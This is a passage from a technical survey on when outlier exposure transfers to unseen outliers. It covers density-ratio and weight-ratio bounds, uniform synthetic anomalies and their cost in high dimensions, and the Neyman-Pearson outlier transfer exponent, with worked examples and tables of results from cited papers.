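Domain-adaptation theory has used the same idea in other forms. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain Adaptation—Can Quantity Compensate for Quality?*, asked whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. Aaronson and colleagues credit them with the ε-weight ratio, written κ(ε) here. It is the smallest value of A(E)/T(E) over all events E that have probability at least ε under T. It lies between 0 and 1. Either a detector misses less than ε of T, or its acceptance region is one of these events, so

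R_T(h) ≤ max( ε, R_A(h)/κ(ε) ).

If T is nowhere more than w times as dense as A, then κ(ε) is at least 1/w for every ε. Ignoring events rarer than ε allows for test outliers that A doesn't cover, as the uncovered share does in the partial bound. In the example with w = 5 and 10% uncovered, if an event has probability 0.2 under T, up to half of that probability can come from uncovered outliers. The other half must have probability at least 0.1/5 = 0.02 under A, so κ(0.2) is at least 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. A missed-outlier rate of 2% on A then gives R_T ≤ 20% again.

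Aaronson and colleagues show that a larger training sample can compensate for a mismatch between the training and test distributions when κ(ε) is positive. Their theorem takes the standard sample-size formula for learning a rule with error ε and replaces ε with ε·κ(ε). With κ(ε) = 0.1, the learner needs about ten times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For the far and opposite outliers, κ(ε) is zero at every ε, so no sample from A is large enough.

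Another variant averages the density ratio instead of taking its largest value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

R_T(h) ≤ √( R_A(h) · E_A[ (t/a)² ] ).

The logarithm of the expectation is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between T and A. Higher orders use higher powers of the ratio, and the bound approaches w·R_A(h) as the order goes to infinity.

Averaging helps when the ratio is large only in a small region. Suppose 99% of test outliers come from A and 1% come from a region that holds only 0.01% of A. The ratio there is about 101, but the average of its square under A is only about 2. For a detector with R_A = 0.1%, the multiplicative bound is about 10% and the Rényi bound is 4.5%. The partial bound with w = 1 is lower still, at 1.1%, because it counts all test outliers from the small region as errors. If test outliers fall where A has no mass, as with far and opposite outliers, the Rényi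 divergence is infinite.

### Coverage in the features that a detector uses

Most detectors do not use every detail of an input. Suppose a detector decides using only features φ(x). It accepts an input when φ(x) falls in some set S, so R_A(h) and R_T(h) are the probabilities of S under the two feature distributions. The multiplicative bound therefore holds with w_φ, the largest ratio between the feature densities, in place of w. The ratio at each feature value is an average of the input density ratio over inputs with that value, so w_φ is never larger than w, and it can be finite when w is infinite.

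The table shows what three features do to the running example.

| Feature | P | A | Far outliers | Opposite outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | [0, 2] | [4, 6] | [8, 10] | [−4, −2] |
| Distance from 1 | [0, 1] | [3, 5] | [7, 9] | [3, 5] |
| Whether x > 3 | no | yes | yes | no |

If a detector's only feature is the distance from 1, it cannot tell the opposite outliers from the auxiliary ones. For opposite outliers, w_φ = 1 and R_T(h) = R_A(h), even though A and T do not overlap on the line. Far outliers remain uncovered with this feature. If the feature is instead whether x exceeds 3, far outliers have w_φ = 1, but opposite outliers look exactly like ordinary data, so no detector based on this feature can catch them without flagging all of P.

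Both features separate P from A perfectly, so training on P and A gives no basis for choosing between them. Feature coverage is hard to rely on because neural networks learn their features during training. Outlier exposure rewards a network for keeping information that separates P from A, but not for keeping information that separates P only from T. Two image collections can therefore look alike to a person and differ greatly in the learned features, or look different and have similar learned features. An experimenter can calculate w_φ only after training and with a sample from T.

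The features must allow a low R_A at the permitted false-alarm rate as well as a small w_φ. A constant feature has w_φ = 1 for every T, but a detector that uses it must accept everything or flag everything. Because learned features may fit the particular outliers in the training set, the experimenter should measure R_A on auxiliary outliers held out from training.

### A result of this kind for prediction

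The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues, which applies to rules that use at most k of n features, also has a version for partial coverage. This version requires a weight ratio of at least κ on the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses, at most 2k in total. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every k-feature rule that fits the training data, so the learner may pick any of them after seeing the sample, though the choice affects which test distributions the rule carries over to.

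The condition applies to the joint distribution of the relevant features. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. They always match in A and always differ in T. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both, but the two joint distributions do not overlap. A detector that flags inputs whose features match catches all of A and none of T.

Another theorem drops the assumption that some rule is always right. Let opt be the lowest training error in the class, and let λ be the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule achieves. The rule with the fewest training mistakes has test error at most (opt + λ)/κ + ε. With opt = 1%, λ = 3% and κ = 0.2, this bound is 20% plus ε. The sample size grows as 1/(κε)², so for the same ε, κ = 0.2 requires 25 times as many examples as full coverage (κ = 1).

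Aaronson and colleagues also replace individual features with projections onto a few directions, which is closer to what the first layer of a neural network computes. This version needs more data because, for simple linear rules, the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of features n rather than log n. If the rule applied to the projection is a square wave, the VC dimension can be infinite, since tilting the direction slightly changes how the wave labels distant points.

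They illustrate the theory with US census data. They trained a linear model to predict from 711 columns whether Californians earned more than $50,000, then applied it to Texans. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many columns it used.

| Columns used (average) | Balanced accuracy, held-out California | Balanced accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
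| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Adding columns beyond about 100 barely changed accuracy in California but eventually greatly reduced it in Texas. The models with more columns also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues measured these differences one column at a time, so they treat the result as an association, not a check of the theorem's condition.

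The theorem carries over to outlier exposure only in part. The transfer from A to T is simpler for outliers because they all have the correct label "flag", so the true rule on outliers uses no features and only the detector's own features need coverage. But sparsity can be a weakness in a detector. In prediction, a few relevant features may be enough for every test distribution of interest. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, should ignore the top-left pixel, which has nothing to do with the answer. An outlier, however, can differ from ordinary data in any feature, so the features relevant to detection can change with each new kind of outlier. Suppose a machine has ten sensors and every fault in A shows up as a high temperature. A sparse detector will use temperature alone, so it will miss a new fault that shows up only as vibration and has the same temperature distribution as ordinary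 data.

### Anomaly detection as classification against a reference

Synthetic outliers can cover inputs that no collection of real outliers reaches. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) gives a theoretical basis for using them. The user chooses a level c and a reference distribution U with a known density u(x), often the uniform distribution. An input x counts as anomalous if the density of ordinary data there, p(x), is at most c·u(x).

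Finding this region looks like a density-estimation problem, but a classifier can solve it. Give ordinary data the label "accept" and a total weight of 1/(1 + c). Draw synthetic outliers from U and give them the label "flag" and a total weight of c/(1 + c). The weighted error of a detector with false-alarm rate F(h) is

[ F(h) + c · U(C_h) ] / (1 + c).

Accepting a small region around x reduces false alarms in proportion to p(x) and increases the penalty for missed synthetic outliers in proportion to c·u(x). The best detector therefore accepts x exactly when p(x) > c·u(x), which is the definition of an ordinary input.

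Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the lowest possible weighted error if and only if the probability of the misclassified region under U shrinks to zero. They also show that a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, reaches this limit for any P that has a density relative to U. The result assumes equal numbers of ordinary points and synthetic outliers in the training set, a sufficiently flexible measure of similarity between points, and regularization that is relaxed at a suitable rate. Because the user can draw from U at will, the weighted error is easy to estimate on a test set, so researchers could compare anomaly detectors without labelled anomalies.

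U(C_h) is the missed-outlier rate when the auxiliary outliers come from U, so the multiplicative bound applies. If U is uniform on a region of volume V, the bound covers every test distribution T inside that region whose density is at most w/V. This density limit is an assumption about T, but the experimenter can state it without seeing any test outliers. The same assumption also covers learned features, because w_φ cannot exceed w.

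Steinwart and colleagues warn that U and c define what counts as an anomaly, so a detector may come very close to the best score against U and still do badly on real network intrusions. For example, a detector that accepts only 0.1% of the reference outside P may miss every intrusion if they all fall within that 0.1%, in which case the density ratio w is at least 1,000. The ideal reference would be the distribution of the intrusions themselves, but the user has to guess it.

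Their own network experiment measured performance only against the reference. It used 11,664 hourly records of outgoing traffic from one computer, with 12 features each, and a uniform reference on the 12-dimensional cube. The new support vector machine and a mixture of Gaussians had much lower weighted errors than an established one-class method and a single Gaussian at nearly every level c. The test set contained no labelled attacks, so the experiment does not show how many attacks any of these methods would catch.

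### A uniform reference in the one-dimensional example

If we replace the auxiliary outliers on [4, 6] with synthetic outliers drawn uniformly from [−10, 10], the synthetic outliers have density 1/20. Far and opposite outliers each have density 1/2 on their own ranges, so w = 10 for both.

The range [0, 2] holds 10% of the reference, so a detector that accepts all of P misses at least 10% of the synthetic outliers. Multiplying by 10 gives a bound of at least 100%, which is useless for such a detector.

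The synthetic outliers inside P need not count if real outliers never fall there. Let S be the support of P. If T avoids S, every missed test outlier lies in C_h but outside S, and

R_T(h) ≤ w · U(C_h outside S).

A detector that accepts [0, 2.2] accepts a length of 0.2 outside P, which is 1% of the reference, so the bound on its miss rate is 10 × 1% = 10%. The detector misses no far or opposite outliers, but the bound must also hold for test outliers spread evenly over [2, 4], which have the same w = 10, and the detector misses exactly 10% of those. If some test outliers fall inside P, their share is added to the bound. For T uniform on [1, 3], the bound is 10% + 50% = 60%, which is exactly the detector's miss rate.

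Using this correction requires some knowledge of S. On the line, knowing that S is an interval is enough, because S must then contain everything between the smallest and largest ordinary points. With 1,000 points, that range has an expected length of about 1.996, and subtracting this length instead of 2 raises the bound only from 10% to 10.2%. For images, the correction again requires estimating the support.

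The overlap affects training less than it affects the uncorrected bound. Ordinary data are ten times as dense as the reference on [0, 2], so accepting [0, 2] minimises the weighted error for any level c below 10. Training with outliers from [4, 6] alone did not distinguish [0, 2] from [−5, 3], but the uniform reference favours [0, 2], which misses 10% of the synthetic outliers, while [−5, 3] misses 40%.

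### Combining known and synthetic anomalies

A purely uniform reference ignores real outliers that the experimenter may already have. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, train on ordinary data, known anomalies and uniform synthetic anomalies together. In effect, the auxiliary distribution becomes a mixture with density

s·a(x) + (1 − s)·u(x),

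where s is the share of known anomalies.

The mixture keeps some coverage everywhere. A test distribution with a density ratio of w to the uniform reference has a ratio of at most w/(1 − s) to the mixture. For far and opposite outliers, the ratio to the reference on [−10, 10] is 10, and the ratio to an equal mixture of that reference and outliers on [4, 6] is 20. For test outliers that resemble the known ones, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.8. For the detector that accepts [0, 2.2], the bound stays at 10% despite the doubling, because the share of the mixture outside P that it misses halves to 0.5%.

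Lau and colleagues describe two problems with using known anomalies alone. First, a classifier may label anomalies as ordinary where ordinary data are rare but known anomalies are rarer still. For example, if all the known patients have high blood pressure, it may label a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy. Second, the function that the network has to learn may be discontinuous. This function, f(x), is the probability that x is ordinary minus the probability that it is anomalous. If ordinary data and known anomalies occupy adjacent regions without overlapping, f jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, and any continuous approximation is wrong by at least 1 somewhere. Adding uniform anomalies makes f continuous, provided the densities of ordinary data and known anomalies are continuous.

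Their convergence theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is a limit on ambiguous inputs, known as the Tsybakov noise condition: for every t > 0, inputs with |f(x)| ≤ t have a total probability of at most a constant times t^q. The second is that f is smooth to a degree v, which for v = 1 means that a small change in x causes at most a proportional change in f. Let n be the smallest of the three sample sizes and d the number of input dimensions. With high probability, the excess risk of the best-fitting network, meaning its weighted error minus the lowest achievable, is at most of order

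( (ln n)⁴ / n )^{ v(q+1) / (d + v(q+2)) }.

Apart from the logarithm, no method can have a better worst-case rate under these assumptions. However, the size of the network in the theorem depends on v and q, which are unknown in practice, and the proof assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss. Since n is the size of the smallest sample, generating a million synthetic anomalies does not improve the rate if only 20 known anomalies are available. The running example also violates the smoothness assumption, because the density of P drops abruptly to zero at the edges. With equal weight on ordinary data and the uniform reference, f jumps from about 0.82 to −1 there.

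The excess risk in the theorem refers to the training mixture, so the theorem alone gives no guarantee for a new kind of anomaly. Adding a density ratio supplies one. Let b be the share of the total training weight that goes to synthetic outliers. Every input that a detector accepts outside S is a mistake that the best classifier avoids, so the excess risk is at least b·U(C_h outside S). If T avoids S and has a density ratio of at most w to U, then

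R_T(h) ≤ (w/b) · excess risk.

If half the weight is on ordinary data and a quarter each is on known and synthetic anomalies, then b = 0.25. With w = 10, an excess risk of 0.1% limits the missed-outlier rate to 4%. This version also handles the synthetic outliers inside P, because the best classifier accepts them too, so they cancel from the excess risk.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on network traffic, two medical datasets, images of manufacturing defects and harmful text. Each time, they trained on one type of known anomaly and tested mostly on others. Adding synthetic anomalies to a plain classifier's training data improved results for 19 of 24 unknown types and five of seven known types. The table gives some results for NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve (higher is better), and the column headings give the number of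 synthetic anomalies relative to the real training data.

| Attack | Random guessing | None | 0.001 times | Equal number | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.744 | 0.793 | 0.763 |
| Probe | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.503 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.609 | 0.553 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.298 |

Without synthetic anomalies, the classifier did worse than random guessing on two of the attacks. The score for privilege escalation fell as the number of synthetic anomalies rose, which is consistent with synthetic anomalies diluting the signal from known ones. The known attack in this experiment is remote access according to the paper's text, but privilege escalation according to its tables.

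The benefit of synthetic anomalies depended on the type of detector. Two methods closely related to plain classification improved on most of the 24 unknown anomaly types, but DeepSAD, which first trains a network to compress and reconstruct its inputs, improved on only nine.

### The cost of dimension

A uniform reference gives useful coverage in one dimension, but w grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the reference is uniform on a cube and the test outliers are uniform on a smaller cube inside it, with half the side length. In one dimension, the smaller cube holds half of the reference, and each further dimension halves that share, so w = 2^d. At d = 10, w is 1,024, and a detector must accept less than 0.01% of the reference outside P to guarantee R_T ≤ 10%. In the running example, the test outliers occupy a tenth of the range, so the corresponding cube in ten dimensions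 would have w = 10 billion.

The next table shows how many synthetic outliers outside P an experimenter would need to verify such a guarantee. It assumes δ = 0.05 and a single detector, chosen in advance, that catches all of these outliers. The last column gives the factor by which all three training samples must grow to halve the bound on the excess risk, using the rate of Lau and colleagues with v = q = 1 and ignoring the logarithm.

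| Dimensions d | w = 2^d | Synthetic outliers needed for R_T ≤ 10% | Growth in sample size to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 4 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 31,000 | 91 times |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31 million | about 2,900 times |
| 119 | about 7 × 10³⁵ | about 2 × 10³⁷ | about 2 × 10¹⁸ times |

The last row corresponds to the setup in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024), which represents the NSL-KDD connections with 119 features and draws synthetic anomalies uniformly from the 119-dimensional cube. The paper calls the uniform distribution the simplest and least biased choice when nothing is known about the real anomalies. Its convergence experiment tests the network on ordinary traffic and more synthetic anomalies, so it measures the error against the reference, not on real attacks.

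For real attacks, even 2^119 is too optimistic, because no finite w exists. Network records include categories such as the protocol, usually coded as zeros and ones, and a uniform distribution on the cube gives zero probability to inputs where a feature is exactly 0 or 1. Steinwart and colleagues mention categorical data as a case where being free to choose another reference is especially important. A reference that draws each category from its possible values would remove this obstacle, but not the exponential growth.

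Density-ratio coverage therefore cannot explain the gains on NSL-KDD. Synthetic anomalies numbering a thousandth of the real training data raised the score for denial-of-service attacks from 0.345 to 0.744, and so few points cannot come close to covering a 119-dimensional cube. They more likely help by changing how the network extrapolates. A few scattered points labelled "anomaly" may stop it from accepting large empty regions, much as a few points spread along a line rule out wide intervals. A bound that reflects this would have to use the shape of the detectors as well as the densities.

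Spreading the synthetic outliers over a small number of features can reduce w. With ten features and test outliers that occupy half the range of each, w is again 1,024, however many dimensions the original inputs have. Lau and colleagues use features from pretrained networks, but these have 1,024 dimensions for images and 384 for text, still far too many for a useful w. Using fewer features makes it more likely that some test outliers have the same feature values as ordinary data, and synthetic outliers in the feature space cannot help a detector catch those.

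## The transfer exponent and shared decision boundaries

Divergences, Wasserstein distances and density ratios compare A with T directly. But outlier exposure uses A only to place a decision boundary, and a boundary learned from A may work just as well for a T that is very different from A. Neyman-Pearson classification theory shows when this happens and how many auxiliary outliers are needed to find the boundary.

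### The best detector under a false-alarm limit

Neyman-Pearson classification minimises missed outliers subject to a limit on false alarms. With F(h) for the false-alarm rate, the problem that a learner can work on in training is to

minimise R_A(h) over h in H, subject to F(h) ≤ α.

The problem that matters in deployment replaces R_A with R_T. Neither problem depends on how often outliers occur, so both suit outliers that are rare or of unknown frequency.

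When H contains every possible detector, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the solution. Let p(x) and a(x) be the densities of P and A. The best detector flags x when

a(x)/p(x) ≥ τ,

where the cut-off τ makes the false-alarm rate exactly α, provided such a cut-off exists. The rule has the same form as that of Steinwart and colleagues, with A in place of the reference distribution and α setting the cut-off.

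For the proof, let h* be this detector and h any other detector within the limit. On inputs that only h* flags, a(x) is at least τ·p(x), and on inputs that only h flags, it is less. So the share of A that h* catches exceeds the share that h catches by at least τ·(F(h*) − F(h)). This lower bound can't be negative, because F(h*) = α and F(h) ≤ α.

Outlier exposure approximates the same rule. Suppose the network is flexible enough to minimise the training objective exactly, and the correct label of every ordinary input is certain. Write s for a(x)/p(x), k for the number of classes and λ for the weight on the outlier penalty. The largest class probability is then

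(1 + λs/k) / (1 + λs),

which falls steadily as s rises. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, it is 1 where s = 0, 0.55 where s = 2, and close to 0.1 where s is very large. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by a/p, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary data gives the Neyman-Pearson detector for A at α = 0.05. The correspondence weakens when some ordinary inputs have ambiguous labels, because the network is then unsure about them for a different reason.

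### Different outliers with the same best detector

For test outliers with density t(x), the best detector flags inputs where t(x)/p(x) is high. If t/p is an increasing function of a/p, both ratios rank the inputs in the same order. Both then give the same flagged region under the limit α, so the best detector for A is also the best for T.

Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, calls an optimality criterion immune to a change of distribution if the best classifier stays the same. His main theorem concerns a related criterion that needs unlabelled test inputs, but the argument about ranking carries over. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, apply this argument to the Neyman-Pearson problem. They show in Proposition 3.2 that every best detector for A is also best for T, at any α between 0 and 1,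 if for every cut-off τ the region where a/p is at least τ is also the region where t/p exceeds some cut-off. The proposition assumes that P, A and T can all produce the same inputs, and that the false-alarm rate changes continuously and strictly with τ.

Proposition 3.6 has a weaker condition, which is that only the region the detector flags at a single α has to match. The ratios may rank inputs differently inside or outside that region without changing the best detector at that α.

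A Gaussian example shows how different the outliers can be. Let P be N(0, 1), A be N(2, 1) and T be N(5, 1), where the first number is the mean and the second the variance. Then

a/p = exp(2x − 2) and t/p = exp(5x − 12.5).

Both ratios increase with x, so at α = 0.05 the best detector flags x ≥ 1.645 in both cases. It misses 36% of A but only 0.04% of T.

An experimenter relying on any of the earlier measures would have had reason not to use A here. The total variation distance between A and T is about 0.87, and the Wasserstein distance is 3. The density ratio t/a is unbounded, so no finite w exists. For thresholds, half the H-divergence is also 0.87, which gives a vacuous bound of 0.36 + 0.87 = 1.23. Keeping the sign of the difference gives a valid bound of 0.36, still far above 0.0004.

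The agreement depends on the false-alarm limit. Without it, a classifier that minimises the average of the two error rates would put its threshold at 1 for P and A, and at 2.5 for P and T. Using the threshold of 1 on T would give an average error of 7.9% instead of 0.6%, nearly all of it from false alarms. With the limit, the ordinary data fix the threshold at 1.645, and the auxiliary outliers are needed only to determine which side to flag.

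If the test outliers instead come from N(−5, 1), the ratio t/p decreases with x, so the best detector flags x ≤ −1.645. The detector learned from A flags the wrong side. The table compares the best detector for each T with the one learned from A.

| Test outliers | Region flagged by the best detector for T | Missed by that detector | Missed by the detector for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | x ≥ 1.645 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
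| Mean −5, standard deviation 1 | x ≤ −1.645 | 0.04% | nearly 100% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.644 ≤ x ≤ 3.690 | 23.85% | 23.88% |

Kalan and Kpotufe use a case like the last row to show that outliers with the same mean can have different best detectors. A narrower T makes very large values of x unlikely to be outliers, so the best detector stops flagging them. With these numbers, the loss from the difference is only 0.03 percentage points, so such a mismatch need not matter much.

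In higher dimensions, there are many more ways for A to differ from P in a different direction than T does. Let P be a standard normal distribution in several dimensions, and let A and T be copies of it with their means moved away from the origin. The best detector for A flags inputs that lie far enough in A's direction, and it is also best for T only if T lies in exactly the same direction. If T's mean is 5 units from the origin, the best detector for T misses 0.04% of T. The detector for A misses 0.4% of T if the two directions differ by 30 degrees, 20% if they differ by 60 degrees, and 95% if they differ by 90 degrees, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. Two directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so A and T are unlikely to share a best detector unless something makes them depart from P in similar ways.

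A more favourable case is contamination. Suppose a share c of the auxiliary set consists of ordinary data and the rest comes from T. Then

a/p = (1 − c)·t/p + c,

which increases with t/p, so the best detector is the same as for pure outliers. Scott cites this as a known immunity of the Neyman-Pearson criterion. Contamination broke the zero-error condition in the disagreement bound, but here it only weakens the signal. Between two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, a difference in R_T shows up as a difference 1 − c times as large in R_A. With half the set contaminated, the learner therefore needs about four times as many auxiliary outliers to see the same difference.

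### Where ordinary data never occur

The ranking argument can fail when A and T occupy separate regions. If A puts no probability in a region, accepting or flagging that region does not change R_A. Several detectors can then tie for best on A but perform very differently on T, as the intervals [0, 2] and [−5, 3] did with the opposite outliers.

Kalan and Kpotufe remove these ties by considering only detectors that flag every input where P has no density. In the running example, with no false alarms allowed, the only detector left accepts exactly [0, 2], which does not depend on A. The auxiliary outliers matter only where outliers and ordinary data overlap, because that is where we must choose which ordinary inputs to flag.

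One of their examples has both kinds of region. The ordinary data distribution P has a triangular density on [−2, 2] with its peak at 0, A is uniform on [1, 2], and T is uniform on [4/3, 8/3]. With a false-alarm limit of 1/32, the best detectors for A flag [1.5, 2]. (Kalan and Kpotufe give the limit as 1/16, but that interval holds 1/32 of P.) Half of T lies above 2, where neither P nor A has any density. These detectors do equally well on A whether or not they also flag the region above 2, but flagging it reduces the share of T they miss from five eighths to one eighth, the lowest possible under the limit.

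The remedy assumes that the learner knows exactly where the density of P is zero. A finite sample does not determine this, as the earlier example with 10,000 cells showed.

The rule is also sensitive to changes in P that are too small to notice. If P is N(0, 1), its density is positive everywhere, so the restriction excludes nothing, and the detector learned from N(2, 1) misses nearly all outliers from N(−5, 1). If P is instead cut off at −3 and 3, which removes 0.27% of its probability, the restricted detector must flag everything below −3, so it misses only 2.3% of those outliers. Yet about three quarters of samples of 100 points from the full distribution contain nothing outside [−3, 3], so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

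### The outlier transfer exponent

When the same detector is best for both A and T, unlimited data from A is enough to learn it. But if few of the outliers in A fall near the decision boundary, locating that boundary from a finite sample may take many samples.

The outlier transfer exponent measures this. Let h_A be the best detector for A in the class H under the limit α. If several tie, take the one that misses the most test outliers. Kalan and Kpotufe call ρ an outlier transfer exponent if there are positive constants C and r such that

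[ R_T(h) − R_T(h_A) ]₊ ^ρ ≤ C · [ R_A(h) − R_A(h_A) ]₊

for every h in H with F(h) ≤ α + r. The notation [u]₊ means u if u is positive and zero otherwise. They adapted the definition from one that Hanneke and Kpotufe had introduced for ordinary classification in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020).

Taking the ρ-th root of the condition bounds how much more of T a detector can miss. If C = 1 and the detector misses 1% more of A than h_A does, it can miss at most 1% more of T when ρ = 1, 10% more when ρ = 2, and about 32% more when ρ = 4.

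An example from the paper shows that the transfer exponent can take any value ρ ≥ 1. Let P be N(−1, 1), let T be uniform on [0, 1], and let A have density ρx^(ρ−1) on [0, 1]. The detectors flag intervals [t, 1], with −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. Let the limit α be the probability of [0, 1] under P, about 13.6%. Detectors within this limit have t ≥ 0, and t = 0 is best for both A and T. A detector with a larger t misses a share t of T and a share t^ρ of A, so the exponent is ρ with C = 1.

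The table shows how little of A lies near the boundary when ρ is large.

| ρ | Share of T missed at t = 0.1 | Share of A missed at t = 0.1 | Expected number of those misses among 1,000 auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

With ρ = 4, a sample of 1,000 auxiliary outliers has about a 90% chance of containing none below 0.1. A detector can then miss a tenth of T without making any training error on outliers.

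If some permitted detector misses nothing in A, a density ratio of at most w implies ρ = 1 with C = w. A finite exponent does not require a bounded density ratio, however. In the example with ρ = 2, the ratio t/a grows without limit near zero, so no finite w exists. The partial-coverage bound is also fairly close to the actual rate in that example. For a detector that misses 1% of A, the bound at its tightest is about 14%, and the actual missed-outlier rate on T is 10%.

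The allowance r is needed because a learner has only a sample of ordinary data and may slightly exceed the false-alarm limit. The size of r can matter a great deal. Suppose the limit is 5% and the class contains two detectors.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | R_A | R_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| g₂ | 8% | 10% | 60% |

If r is below 3%, the definition covers only g₁ and any exponent works. If r is 3% or more, the definition also covers g₂, which does better than g₁ on A and much worse on T, so no finite exponent works. Kalan and Kpotufe make the general point in Proposition 4.2. A learner with too little ordinary data to rule out g₂ may choose it because it catches more auxiliary outliers.

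### What a finite set of auxiliary outliers can achieve

The exponent turns a sampling bound on A into one on T. Let ĥ be the detector that misses the fewest of m auxiliary outliers while meeting the false-alarm limit on the ordinary sample, with a small tolerance. Let h_T be the best detector in the class for T under the limit. For a class of VC dimension d, the argument has three steps:

1. With high probability, ĥ misses at most about √(d/m) more of A than h_A does, ignoring constants and logarithms.
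2. By the definition of ρ, it misses at most about (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)) more of T than h_A does.
3. By definition, h_A misses Δ = R_T(h_A) − R_T(h_T) more of T than h_T does.

Adding the last two gives

excess error on T ≤ Δ + constant · (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)),

again ignoring logarithms. Excess error here means the detector's missed-outlier rate minus that of h_T, or zero if the difference is negative.

Theorem 4.4 of Kalan and Kpotufe shows that no learner can do much better in general. Suppose that it also has m_T real test outliers. For any class with a finite VC dimension d of at least 3, any α below ½ and any learner that usually keeps its false-alarm rate below α + 2α/d, some P, A and T with exponent at most ρ and mismatch at most Δ make the expected excess error on T at least

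c · min{ Δ + (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/m_T)^(1/2) },

where c is a fixed positive number. In plain outlier exposure m_T is zero, so only the part with Δ and ρ remains. When real test outliers are available, an adaptive procedure matches the bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing Δ or ρ.

The next table shows the term with ρ, ignoring constants. With d = 10, the first column of rates corresponds to 100,000 auxiliary outliers.

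| ρ | Rate when d/m = 0.0001 | Outliers needed for a rate of 0.1 | Growth in m needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 × d | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10,000 × d | 16 times |
| 4 | about 0.32 | 100 million × d | 256 times |

For a small class, the proof uses only three inputs, x₀, x₁ and x₂. Ordinary data fall on x₁ and x₂ with probability α each, and otherwise on x₀. The false-alarm limit lets the detector flag x₁ or x₂ but not both. Outliers fall only on x₁ and x₂, and one is slightly more common than the other in both A and T. The learner has to use A to find out which one, but their probabilities differ by only ε^ρ in A. They differ by ε in T, so choosing the wrong one adds ε to the missed-outlier rate on T.

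Suppose A puts 50.5% of its outliers on one input and 49.5% on the other, so ε^ρ = 0.01. Among 10,000 auxiliary outliers, the more common input appears 5,050 times on average, with a standard deviation of 50. In about 16% of samples it appears less often than the other, and a learner that chooses by count then chooses wrongly. The data from A look the same whether ρ is 1, 2 or 4, but the effect of this mistake on T differs. If ρ = 1, T has the same split as A, and the mistake increases the error on T by 0.01. If ρ = 2, T is split 55% to 45% and the increase is 0.1. If ρ = 4, T is split about 66% to 34% and the increase is about 0.32.

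For larger classes, Kalan and Kpotufe use many such pairs, and the learner has to get each of them right, so the rate depends on d/m instead of 1/m. The Δ term comes from a separate construction in which A is the same for a family of test distributions with different best detectors. More outliers from such an A can't help, because they carry no information about which T applies.

A particular problem can be easier than the worst case. In the example with intervals [t, 1], the learner can set t to the smallest auxiliary outlier. The share of T that it misses is then about m^(−1/ρ). With 10,000 auxiliary outliers, this is roughly 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 for ρ = 1, 2 and 4, much lower than the rates in the table. The rates are lower because the best detector in this example misses no outliers, so a single auxiliary outlier below t is enough to reject a candidate.

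*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) proves a version of the upper bound that uses a continuous loss and replaces the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity. This version covers networks with bounded weights. The transfer exponent plays the same role, but the paper's basic upper bound contains 4Δ instead of Δ. The paper describes Δ as the accuracy beyond which auxiliary data stop helping.

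One of their experiments shows that the combined effect of Δ and ρ can be large. They trained networks to recognise heavy rain from six weather measurements at a false-alarm limit of 5%, using heavy-rain records from a distant location as auxiliary outliers. The two locations were in the United States and Africa. A network trained with 2,500 of these records missed 70% of heavy rain at the target location, while one trained with only 50 local records missed 40%. The best possible detector misses at most 40%, so the first network's excess error was at least about 30 percentage points. The comparison can't distinguish a large Δ from a large ρ, and only the effect of Δ would persist with more data.

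Like the divergence, Δ and ρ can't be estimated without test outliers. The theory still gives some reason to choose an A with outliers near the boundary, because a detector can learn the boundary sooner from them. Outliers far from the ordinary data may be easy to flag but provide little information about where the boundary lies. This may also help explain why worst-case training, which moves auxiliary outliers towards the ordinary data, improved detection in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

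*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) generalises the exponent to a function called the transfer modulus. For each ε, the modulus gives the largest excess error on T, relative to a reference detector, among detectors whose excess error on A is at most ε. In the interval example this is ε^(1/ρ), but the modulus can also describe relations that don't follow a power law. *Help Me Help You* (2024), which uses a similar modulus for ordinary transfer learning, acknowledges that the modulus tautologically captures the best performance achievable from source data alone. Like the localized discrepancy, the modulus describes the problem exactly but is useful only when some assumption limits its size.

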